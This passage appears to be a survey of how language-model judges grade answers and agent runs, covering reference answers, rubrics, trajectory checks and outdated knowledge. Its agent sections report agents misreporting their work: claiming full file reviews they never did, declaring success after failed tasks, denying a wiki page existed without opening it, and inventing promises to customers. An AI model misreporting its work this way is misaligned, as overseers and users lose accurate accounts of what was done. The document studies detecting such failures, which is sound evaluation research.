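On the Feedback Bench, training the judge without reference answers hurt its performance more than training it without the rubrics or without the written comments. On Vicuna Bench, leaving out the rubrics hurt almost as much. The judge trained without references still did much better than its base model, so it had learned something about grading that didn't depend on them.

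The Feedback Bench probably exaggerates the loss of accuracy. GPT-4 wrote that test's answers with the reference in view, so a judge given the reference sees exactly what GPT-4 was working from. On Vicuna Bench, GPT-4 wrote the references and also gave the scores that the judge had to match. In both tests, removing the reference also removed an example of the kind of answer GPT-4 prefers, which would matter less if people had given the scores.

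### Removing references only at grading time

In the 2024 experiment, Kim and colleagues removed the reference answer from the prompt without retraining the Prometheus 2 models, which had learned to grade with references. They did the same with several general-purpose models and compared all the scores with human scores.

| Judge | FLASK, with reference | FLASK, without | BiGGen Bench, with reference | BiGGen Bench, without |
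|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 0.679 | 0.616 | 0.599 | 0.554 |
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | 0.555 | 0.411 | 0.472 | 0.424 |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 0.545 | 0.425 | 0.455 | 0.403 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, no judge training | 0.386 or 0.420 | 0.377 | 0.322 | 0.320 |
| Mistral-7B, no judge training | 0.374 or 0.377 | 0.331 | 0.310 | 0.305 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.374 or 0.450 | 0.354 | 0.252 | 0.236 |

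Three judges have two figures for FLASK because the paper gives different values in different tables. The lower figures match the Spearman correlations elsewhere in the paper, so they were probably put in a table of Pearson correlations by mistake. The discrepancy matters most for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which lost 0.020 by the lower figure and 0.096 by the higher one. It is therefore unclear whether general models lose almost nothing on FLASK or a moderate amount. On BiGGen Bench, the two base models lost almost nothing.

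Both Prometheus 2 models lost more without a reference answer than their base models did. Kim and colleagues infer that training with references teaches a judge to base its verdict on the reference. The larger losses support this, but they instead emphasize that the smaller Prometheus 2 did better without references than Mistral-7B did with them. That comparison mainly shows that judge training also helps when there is no reference.

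Comparing trained and untrained models under the same conditions separates the two effects. On BiGGen Bench, training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's correlation by 0.145 with references and by 0.098 without, so about two-thirds of the gain remained. On FLASK, training raised the larger model's correlation by at least 0.135 with references but only 0.034 without. Without references, the 7-billion-parameter version of the first Prometheus was still 7 percentage points more accurate than its base model on the HHH Alignment pairs.

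Some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar prompt, so M-Prometheus, which was trained to grade both with and without references, might lose less accuracy. The 2023 experiment avoids this problem because its judge had never used references. Its losses were larger, but they can't be compared directly with these because the experiment used an older base model and measured agreement with GPT-4.

A test by other researchers, *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable to Prometheus 2. It compared judges' scores with human scores on eight datasets, including FLASK, without references. With full rubrics, Prometheus 2 had an average correlation of 0.266, below the 0.311 of a plain Mistral model. The paper's sample prompts ask for only a score, not a comment followed by a score, which may have hurt a judge trained on one fixed format. Even so, a user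 can't count on Prometheus 2 to beat its base model without a reference.

### When the judge doesn't know the answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) separated the questions a judge could answer from those it couldn't, which none of the experiments above did. It used 200 questions: 40 from the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT Bench and 160 new ones on business and finance. Six models answered every question, giving 1,200 answers. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each answer as correct or incorrect, and the researchers dropped the 13% of answers on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

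Five of the six models then served as judges. Each had also answered the questions, so the researchers could check whether a judge's agreement with the analysts depended on whether it had answered the question correctly. The table shows Cohen's kappa for grading single answers.

| Judge | Judge had answered correctly: no reference | Human reference | Judge had answered wrongly: no reference | Human reference |
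|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

Without a reference answer, four of the five judges were much worse at grading answers to questions they had got wrong themselves than to questions they had got right. The fifth, Yi, had low agreement on both. GPT-4o's agreement was 0.21 on questions it got wrong and 0.67 on questions it got right. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.12, so sampling error can't explain the difference.

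When GPT-4o was given a human reference answer, it agreed with the analysts at least as well on the questions it had got wrong as on the others. Those questions were therefore harder for it to answer, but no harder to grade once it had a reference.

GPT-4o's overall kappa without a reference was 0.48, which hides the 0.21 on the questions it had answered wrongly itself, about 30% of the total. (The overall kappa can be higher than the kappa for either group of questions because the share of correct answers differs between the groups, which changes the agreement expected by chance.) With a weaker judge or harder questions, that percentage would rise and more of the grading would be unreliable.

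The study may somewhat overstate the benefit of a reference, because the analysts had the same human-written references when they marked the answers. All the questions had definite right answers, so the results apply to the fares in the traveller's question, but not directly to whether the advice is clear.

A judge is needed even when there is a good reference. Krumdick and colleagues also tried picking whichever of two answers was more similar to the human reference. Measuring similarity with ROUGE gave a kappa of 0.26, and the best of three models that compare texts by meaning reached 0.38. Given the same references, the five judges reached kappas of 0.50 to 0.87.

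### References written by models

A judge without a reference can write its own before grading, which helps when it can answer the question correctly. When GPT-4o had to choose the more correct of two answers, using its own answer as the reference raised its kappa from 0.51 to 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly, but lowered it from 0.28 to 0.14 on questions it had answered incorrectly. The other four judges also did worse with their own references on questions they had answered incorrectly. Each of the five changes is within the margin of error, but all are in the same direction.

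This is probably because the judge's mistake is now in the prompt, labelled as the correct answer. The risk is especially high when the judge grades answers from its own model, which may well contain the same mistake. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed more wrong answers when grading their own. The difference was particularly large when judges wrote their own references or had none, and human-written references reduced it.

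References from a strong model can be wrong too. The standard MT Bench references, which GPT-4 wrote, were wrong or inconsistent for 15 of the 40 questions. One gives the area of a triangle as 0 when the correct area is 3.

A reference with a mistake in it can be worse than none. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues compared five kinds of reference:

| Reference given to the judge | Kappa with people |
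|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Written by a person, then edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

An irrelevant reference did little harm, but a plausible wrong one led judges to reject correct answers. The difference between the human references and the checked GPT-4o ones was not statistically significant, so a team can save time by having a model draft the references and a person check them. Creating each new finance question and its reference had taken about an hour.

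Krumdick and colleagues also say that a weak judge with good references can beat a strong judge with poor ones. On single answers, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references had a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o with its own references. But when choosing between two answers, GPT-4o with its own references was ahead, with 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56. GPT-4o with human references did better than both, with 0.68 on single answers and 0.85 on pairs.

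References helped less on average in a larger comparison. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models choose between pairs of answers from five datasets with human verdicts. References from GPT-4o raised average accuracy from 73.7% to 79.1%. The weakest judge, Mistral-7B, improved from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B improved only from 85.6% to 85.9%. One mid-sized judge got slightly worse. These datasets cover general instructions, conversation and summaries, where a capable judge often has enough knowledge to choose without a reference.

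The benefit of a reference depended heavily on the prompt. With an older prompt that included the reference but few instructions for using it, average accuracy was 74.0%, hardly better than the 73.3% that judges reached with references they had written themselves. The prompt that reached 79.1% included instructions to check facts, especially numbers, against the reference and to compare how well each answer matched it.

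### When there is no single right answer

When a judge model scores tone, clarity or usefulness, there may be no correct answer. Krumdick and colleagues left out MT Bench's more open-ended questions for this reason. One of them asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and a good post could cover quite different sights from the reference.

The results of Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that knowing the answer matters much less for judging qualities such as engagement and fluency than for judging correctness. On how engaging a text was, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.32 with people's, and those of the far smaller Llama 3 8B had 0.30. On logical correctness, GPT-4 had 0.68 and Llama 3 70B only 0.34. The weaker models gave high scores to solutions that people had marked as wrong. For fluency, measuring how predictable the text was to a model gave a correlation of 0.43, compared with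 about 0.31 for asking the model to grade it. The study didn't test the same judges with references, so this evidence is indirect.

Shi and colleagues tested this more directly by training two models on verdicts from judges with and without references, then comparing the results by type of task. References helped a lot with coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, they made less difference for one model but still helped the other considerably.

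A reference can also lead a judge to penalise good answers that differ from it. The best prompt from Shi and colleagues may make this more likely, because it includes an instruction to discourage content that goes beyond the reference.

Giving the judge several references reduces this risk. *MORQA* (2025) tested model judges on medical questions with up to three expert answers each. Using more than one reference generally raised the correlation with human ratings by 5 to 10 percentage points. It didn't consistently help on a set of dermatology questions, possibly because the available answers varied so much in quality and content.

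### Can a rubric replace the reference?

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, compared rubrics with reference answers on 115 software patches at Google. Every patch passed the test that had revealed the bug, but some didn't fix it. For each bug, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric from the bug report and the known correct fix, and engineers edited it. The same model then judged the patches.

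| What the judge received | Kappa with people | Share of valid patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric edited by engineers | 0.57 | 93% |
| Correct fix, used as a reference | 0.39 | 84% |
| Unedited rubric | 0.38 | 66% |

The unedited rubrics often required details of the known fix that other valid fixes didn't need. Engineers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting requirements. The comparison is biased towards the edited rubrics, because the people who labelled the patches used them. The drafts were also based on a correct fix, so the comparison doesn't show that rubrics work without a reference.

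*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics that people had written from the question alone. Each rubric usually has four to six yes-or-no checks. Judge models chose between two answers in each of 1,147 pairs, using no rubric, one the judge had written, or the human-written one.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
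| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The researchers chose pairs that would mislead a judge, for example because the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gains would probably be smaller on ordinary answers. But the gap between human and model-written rubrics is still large. One user asked what 120,000 would save over 30 years but didn't give an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic instead, and the judge using it preferred an answer that had made up a rate of 3%.

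A judge that writes its own rubric therefore has much the same weakness as one that writes its own reference. The rubric will leave out anything important that the judge fails to identify. More computation didn't solve this. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed at about 57% when it used more of its own rubrics for each question, but rose to 75.4% with just two items from a human rubric.

A more detailed rubric can't replace that knowledge either. In Murugadoss and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo's scores had a correlation of 0.468 with human scores when it was given only the criterion's name, and 0.469 when it was given the full rubric. Rubrics helped more with unusual qualities, such as how surprising a story was. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, found that short human-written criteria worked better when they included examples. Having a model expand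 the criteria lowered the judge's agreement with people by 15 to 20%.

Rewriting a rubric can make judges look more reliable without making them more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified the parts of a rubric that judges interpreted differently, without using any human scores. On a set of news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.577 to about 0.646, but their agreement with experts didn't measurably change.

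For factual questions, a rubric helps most when it includes part of the answer. If an item is only "states the total cost", the judge has to work out the total itself. "Gives the total as €235, including seat fees" works as a small reference answer, and the agent is still free to organise its advice. *ResearchQA* (2025) took its rubrics for scholarly questions from published survey articles. These rubrics narrowed the gap between judge–expert agreement and agreement among experts from 12.7% to 9.6%. The judge was still too generous, marking 26% of rubric items as completely covered, about twice as many as the experts did.

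Judges may also be too generous without a reference because most answers look good on their own. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports this pattern in tests of 12 judges, including Prometheus 2. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave both answers the same score in about 42% of pairs where GPT-4 had preferred one. It gave GPT-4's less preferred answer the higher score in only about 7%.

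## Can a judge grade an agent from its final answer alone?

A judge that reads only an agent's final answer can assess the writing and the advice, but not whether the agent did the work behind them. Suppose the agent in the rail example writes, "I checked both fares today, and the regional pass costs €180." It may have opened the fare page, or it may have remembered an old price without searching. The sentence is the same either way, so the judge has no basis for grading the two runs differently. A reference answer would expose a wrong price, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had looked up a correct one.

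### Faults that don't show in the answer

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this with a simulated customer-service desk. A script handled refund requests correctly by looking up the order, reading the policy, checking eligibility, and paying the refund or passing the case on. Software then made 300 faulty versions, changing one step in each. In 200 of them, the reply to the customer was identical to the original. For example, an agent could skip the eligibility check but still refund the right amount.

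The judge was Qwen2.5, a general model with 14 billion parameters. When it saw only the request and the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of these 200 faults, depending on the type. That looks like partial success, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore measures the difference:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of the matching correct runs flagged

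A judge that sees only the request and the reply cannot detect a fault that leaves the reply unchanged, because its input is the same with or without the fault. For such faults, Δ is zero on average, however capable the judge is. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of 100 correct runs.

But a judge that reads the steps may miss problems in the answer. In another 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure but added one of four invented promises to its reply. One reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, which no step mentioned. The judge checked all six steps, found them in order and passed the run. It caught one of the four promises every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. A separate check of the reply against the steps might help, though Mohammadi did not test one. A smaller judge, with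 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of all 400 runs, so its verdicts were useless.

Some faults show in the final answer. When Qwen2.5 itself acted as the agent in 60 runs, rule checks found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. The judge flagged 11 of these from the answer alone and only 6 from the steps. But it also wrongly flagged 18 of the other 47 runs from the answer alone, compared with 4 from the steps.

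### How often agents misreport their work

False reports are common even among leading models. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, then compared their reports with the logs. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, even though seeing one distinctive line of a file counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those runs, the report claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

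The judge in this study, Claude Opus 4.8, read the agent's final report and a program-compiled list of the files the agent had and hadn't opened, but not the logs. This compromise takes little compute when the important facts about a run fit into a short list.

Giving a judge the whole record of a run may not be enough to catch a false claim of success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that claimed success when the records they were supposed to change showed otherwise. In customer-service tasks where only the agent could make changes, these false successes made up 45–48% of failures. Advani measured how well judges spotted them by AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen run without one. Guessing gives 0.5, and none of the five judges exceeded 0.65 with any of five prompting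 methods. The judges tended to trust confident closing language. A simple detector based on word counts reached 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks of the same kind, but it needed labelled examples to learn from.

### An agent that denied a page existed

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) gives an example from a simulated company, with 72 people inside and outside it and a log of 22,530 events. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was asked whether anyone had created a page involving someone called Jamie in the company's internal wiki on 2 March 2026 and, if not, which step in the process had been missed. The agent wrongly answered that no such page existed. Its explanation was fluent and consistent, and it cited a meeting and a different wiki page, but the agent had never opened the page in question.

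Flynt gave two general models the question and the agent's answer, but no reference answer. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer 0.90 out of 1 and credited the agent with checking "all Confluence activity on that date" (Confluence is the wiki software). ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. GroundEval, Flynt's automatic check, scored it 0.

The zero came from comparing the answer with the company's event log, where the page appears. The record of the agent's searches received a separate score of 0.273. That would fit an agent that opened three of the eleven documents it was supposed to check, although the paper elsewhere describes its coverage as zero. The two judges had neither the event log nor the search record, and they would probably have caught the error if they'd had a reference answer stating that the page exists. The example is good evidence that a strong model can accept a false denial, but it doesn't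 show how often this happens because it covers only one answer.

The check itself uses no language model. It works in four steps:

1. An adapter, a piece of software written for the agent's framework, runs the agent and records its tool calls, the results and the final answer.
2. From this record, GroundEval drafts a "contract" that lists what an agent has to check, which sources it may use and which dates apply.
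3. A person corrects the draft.
4. A program scores each later run against the contract, so the same record always gets the same score.

The contract doesn't prescribe an exact sequence of steps. For a claim that something doesn't exist, it lists the places an agent must search before saying so. For a question about what someone could have known on 5 March, it rules out a document from 12 March, even if that document contains the right answer. The program combines the scores as

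S = (wₐSₐ + wₜSₜ)(1 − v)²

Here Sₐ is the score for the answer, Sₜ is the score for the search record, and v is the rate of violations such as opening forbidden or later documents. For claims of absence, the weights wₐ and wₜ are 0.3 and 0.7. The wiki answer has no violations to deduct, so it gets 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.273, or 0.191.

This precision takes a lot of preparation. Somebody has to know what happened, which is easy in a simulated company and much harder on the open web. An agent without an adapter can't take part, and the record leaves out evidence that reached the agent by another route, such as text already in its prompt. If the first run never touched a relevant database, the human reviewer has to notice that the database is missing from the contract. Flynt also excludes style, persuasiveness and other subjective qualities, so the check can't replace a judge for those.

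### Judging web agents from their steps

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison with human experts. Four models acted as web agents on tasks such as shopping, posting to forums and updating office software. Six experts reviewed the 1,302 trajectories and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, caused side effects or repeated actions without making progress. In a subset where two experts labelled each trajectory, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

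The researchers then tested 12 judges. Most received the goal, the agent's actions, its stated reasoning for each action and a view of the final page. The table gives each judge's precision and recall. Precision is the share of the runs a judge passed that had succeeded. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of successful runs that the judge passed.

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
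| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.7% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judging method | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each one passed were failures. Precision depends on how often agents succeed, so the same judge would have higher precision with better agents. Here the agents succeeded only about 27% of the time. At that rate, GPT-4o's figures mean it passed about 13% of the failed runs.

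The benchmarks' own rules, by contrast, were too strict. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. The judges were also more lenient with some agents than with others. On the WebArena tasks, experts gave the GPT-4o agent a success rate of 42.3% and the Qwen agent 33.3%, but the GPT-4o judge gave them 50.0% and 52.6%, which reversed their order.

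Lù and colleagues also varied what they gave GPT-4o mini of the final page. An accessibility tree is a text outline of a page's contents, the kind screen readers use.

| View of the final page | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 73.9% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |

Seeing the page helped the judge recognise successes but did little to stop it from passing failures. Adding the tree to the screenshot lowered precision, and the researchers suspect the extra material distracted the judge.

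Precision is probably low because the judge also reads the agent's own account of its work. One agent failed several times to filter a list, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. Another agent had to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the basket, and the judge described this as a purchase. The judges did worst on side effects, where even the most precise one was correct on only 14% of the runs it flagged.

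Newer judges are much stricter. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), recent general models had 77–89% precision but only 35–65% recall on the same benchmark. The researchers cut the agent's reasoning to 400 characters per step, and seeing less of the agent's own account may have helped the judges. These judges would be suitable for choosing successful runs to train on, but would badly underestimate an agent's success rate.

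Training a model to judge one kind of agent doesn't always help it judge other kinds. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested WebJudge-7B, a model fine-tuned to judge web agents, on 931 runs by phone agents. Its accuracy was 76.3%, lower than that of all 30 main judges in the comparison. GPT-5-mini, a general model, reached 90.8% with a simple prompt.

### Prometheus 2 on tool-calling plans

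*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests judges, including Prometheus 2, on tool-calling plans. A plan is the list of tool calls a model proposes before any of them runs, so the judge sees no tool results or final answer. The benchmark has 3,808 invented office tasks, each with 8 to 19 available tools and a known correct plan of two to five calls. Five models wrote plans for three versions of each request, from explicit to vague.

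A program compared each plan with the correct one on four qualities: choice of tools, parameter names, order of calls and coverage of the request. Six general models judged the same qualities with scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. If p is the program's score for one quality and j is the judge's, their agreement is

1 − |p − j|

Prometheus 2 can apply only one rubric at a time, so the researchers ran it four times on each plan. They used its standard template with a 1-to-5 rubric for each quality, then converted the results to the other judges' format. In the runs with a reference, they supplied the correct plan as the reference answer. The table averages the published results over all five models and three versions of the requests.

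| Judge | With the correct plan | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 88.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.7% | 85.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.0% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.7% | 85.3% |
| Prometheus 2 | 60.4% | 62.9% |

These percentages make the general judges look better than they were. Most plans were good, so a judge that gave every plan full marks would have scored about 83%, going by the program's average scores. Without the correct plan, the general judges beat that by only one to three points. Their prompt also included an instruction to give full marks unless there was a clear violation.

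Prometheus 2 did far worse than this simple strategy. It agreed with the program least on parameter names (43.5% when it had the correct plan) and coverage (56.4%). Its kappa with each of the general judges was at most 0.07, barely better than chance. Part of the gap may come from the conversion between scales, or from a template that lacks the general judges' instruction about full marks. Even so, a user has no reason to expect good results from Prometheus 2 on tool calls, which look very different from the prose it was trained to grade.

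The correct plan lowered Prometheus 2's agreement in all 15 combinations of model and version, by about 2.5 points on average, although references had clearly helped it on chatbot answers. Gemini also did worse with the correct plan. To find out why, Verma and colleagues gave it a plan from an unrelated task. On vague requests, its agreement was 78.9% with either plan and 84.6% with none, so it seems to have relied too heavily on whatever reference it received. They did not repeat this experiment with Prometheus 2, so the cause of its smaller loss is unknown.

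The program is not a perfect standard either. Human annotators checked its scores on 120 difficult plans, with one annotator per plan. They accepted 92.7% of the scores, but only 82.5% of those for parameter names, often because the program had deducted marks for an extra parameter they thought was harmless.

### When the trajectory is too long

Both generations of Prometheus were trained on inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, which leaves little room for an agent's steps. Lù and colleagues allowed their web agents up to 40,000 tokens of input at a time, so the input for a single action could be nearly ten times the longest that Prometheus was trained on. Newer general models accept much longer inputs, but length can still cause problems. In *AgentJudgeBench*, the judgements that still failed after two retries were mostly on the longest plans.

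Anyone who shortens a trajectory has to choose what to cut. Cutting the end of the rail agent's record could remove its last fare check, while cutting every web page to its first few lines could remove the €10 seat fee. The judge might then mark a true statement as unsupported, or miss a false one because the page contradicting it was gone. The same problem arose when Prometheus 2 graded shortened Co-STORM reports.

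Splitting the record into pieces avoids some of the cutting, but *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) warns that careless splits can separate an action from its result. Its method divides the record only at safe points and carries a memory from one piece to the next. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) instead fits the whole run into a fixed number of characters. It keeps the task and the order of the steps, removes repeated tool results, shortens long ones, and cuts text off outright only as a last resort.

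A judge can also overlook evidence it has been given. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a study of long computer tasks, describes judges that confirm the requested file exists but miss the one action that makes the run unacceptable. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash full transcripts, including every tool call, along with the code of a rule-based grader. Gemini still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the grader caught. When it was also given the server's logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. For a rule such as "never send a payment without approval", a few lines of code are more reliable than a judge.

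Some facts are missing from the log, such as a database change that no tool call reported. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* gives this as one reason to let judges use tools and gather their own evidence.

### What the answer alone is enough for

For many qualities, all the evidence is in the question and the answer. A judge doesn't need the rail agent's searches to decide whether its advice is clear, well organised and suited to a traveller who wants to visit one extra city. It can also notice when the answer contradicts itself or leaves part of the question out. Other questions need more:

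| Question about the rail-pass answer | What the judge needs |
|---|---|
| Does it clearly recommend one option? | The answer |
| Do the listed costs add up to the stated total? | The answer |
| Does it deal with the missing city? | The question and the answer |
| Did the agent open the fare page? | The record of tool calls |
| Does the €180 match the page it opened? | The tool results |
| Is €180 still the price? | A current source |

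A rubric that gives one score for accuracy, research and writing can lead the judge to infer the quality of the research from the writing. Scoring them separately is better, with a program checking whatever can be verified from the tool record. *Claw-Eval* does this, using rules for checkable actions and a model judge for open-ended qualities. The current price is harder to check, because even a complete record of the agent's steps may contain an outdated fare page.

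## Why do judges misgrade questions whose answers change?

Fares, laws and office-holders change after a judge model's training cutoff, so a judge with no reference answer or search tool may mark a current fare wrong and an outdated one right. Nobody seems to have published a test of how often Prometheus, or any other model trained to grade, makes these mistakes. The evidence comes from studies of general models used as judges and of models that answer questions themselves.

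### How fast answers change

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions whose categories are the usual way to sort questions by how often their answers change. A never-changing question, such as which breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping, has an answer that almost never changes. The answer to a slow-changing question, such as how many models Tesla sells, typically changes over several years. The answer to a fast-changing question, such as what Brad Pitt's latest film is, typically changes within a year or less. The remaining questions rest on a false premise. By these definitions, who holds a political office is usually a slow-changing question, and what a rail pass costs is a fast-changing one.

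Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, to make the answer key easier to maintain. FreshQA therefore barely covers share prices or fares that move with demand. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, use a finer scale of twelve classes, from "within an hour" to "never". They also record whether the pace of change depends on circumstances, as it does for about 28% of their 4,031 questions. For instance, the leader of the Olympic medal table changes often during the Games and not at all between them. A language model assigned the classes, and people agreed with 76% of those they checked, so even deciding which questions need a fresh answer is error-prone.

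Some questions include a date. For example, "What did the regional pass cost in February 2024?" has a fixed answer, and today's price would be wrong.

| Kind of question | Rail example | Risk for a judge with old knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes | In which year did the line open? | None from ageing |
| Changes slowly | Who runs the railway? | Small at first, growing each year |
| Changes fast | What does the regional pass cost? | High within months |
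| States its own date | What did the pass cost in February 2024? | The judge may apply the price from another period |

### What the judge compares the answer with

*SAGE* (2025), a study of search-assisted grading, points out that a reference-free judge relies entirely on the knowledge in its weights for facts. *JudgeLM* (2023) describes training an early judge model on examples both with and without references, so that it would use a reference when it had one and its pre-trained knowledge otherwise.

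For a fact that has changed, the verdict then depends on which version the judge knows:

| What the judge knows | Agent gives the current answer | Agent gives the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| The current fact | Passes, correctly | Fails, correctly |
| Only the old fact | Fails, wrongly | Passes, wrongly |
| Neither | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |

Prometheus must give a score from 1 to 5 even when it doesn't know the answer. GPT-4, by contrast, declined to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions that Vu and colleagues gave it in 2023. When the judge can't check the facts, a confident, well-organised answer will probably score best. Wording alone can predict many human verdicts. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simple graders that read only the surface form of the answers, and these reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five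 public datasets.

A judge may also rely on a fact that was already outdated at its training cutoff. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes models that name whoever held a post at their cutoff from models that name someone who had already left by then. In its example, a model asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 answers Tuchel instead of the correct answer, Luis Enrique. A judge with such outdated knowledge could fail an answer that was already correct when the judge's training ended.

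The best evidence that memory affects grading comes from an experiment that did supply references. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 general models to grade answers against a given reference, then replaced it with a wrong one that conflicted with the judge's memory. A judge that followed its instructions would have graded equally well with either reference. On FreshQA questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 89.6% when the false reference was plausible, and from 97.1% to 64.3% when it was a random answer of the same type. Judges often rejected answers that matched the new reference, so accuracy fell especially far on those. When the replacement matched the judge's memory, accuracy barely changed, so the conflict with memory was the cause.

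A real price change is more like the plausible swap than the random one, so the smaller drop is the better guide. GPT-5 lost at most 2.4 points on FreshQA, so newer models may follow references more faithfully. But if a judge's memory can sometimes override an answer in the prompt, it should matter more when the prompt contains no answer. Lee and colleagues also found a smaller effect on fast-changing questions, possibly because models are less confident about the answers. A judge may therefore more often have neither the old nor the new price in memory than rely on the old one.

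Even a judge that knows the current fact may still misgrade an answer. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) studies models that answer a question correctly from memory but get it wrong after reading a genuine but outdated document. An agent that quotes last year's fare page might mislead a judge in the same way, although the study concerns models that answer questions, not judges.

### Missing knowledge, the wrong date or the wrong rubric

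The most obvious cause is that the answer changed after the judge's training data ended. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives an example from German law. Since 1 January 2025, a tenant has been able to object to a landlord's notice by email, but the law used to require a signed letter. A judge trained on the earlier law could mark down an agent for correctly saying that email is enough. The researchers found severe failures when models answered questions about such amendments from memory.

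A published cutoff date is only a rough guide to what information a judge lacks. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because different stages of training used data from different periods. Such a judge could have information about one fare change but not another from the same month.

A judge can also have the right fact and apply it to the wrong date. Suppose the railway announced a year ahead that the regional pass would go up from €165 to €180 on 1 March, and the judge's training data included the announcement. If the judge grades as though it were still the previous autumn, it will treat €165 as the current price.

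Models tend to place the present near the end of their training. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this by asking models for the year and by checking their verb tenses, since a model that continues "In 2024 there" with "was" is treating 2024 as past. For models trained to follow instructions, both methods gave a year within one year of the training cutoff. Stating a different year in the prompt changed the year the model gave 94.6% of the time, but changed the year implied by its verb tenses only 1.7% of the time. The study did not involve grading, so it is unclear whether the old date still affects a judge's scores when the prompt states a new one.

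Recent models can handle dates well when the prompt contains all of them. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had judges grade answers that cited internet technical standards, some of which newer standards had replaced. Some questions were about a date before the replacement existed, when citing the old standard was correct. The four judges in the main test, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted nearly all of these answers. An open 32-billion-parameter model used in the pilot flagged almost every old citation whatever the date, so it would have scored very well on a test that contained only outdated answers.

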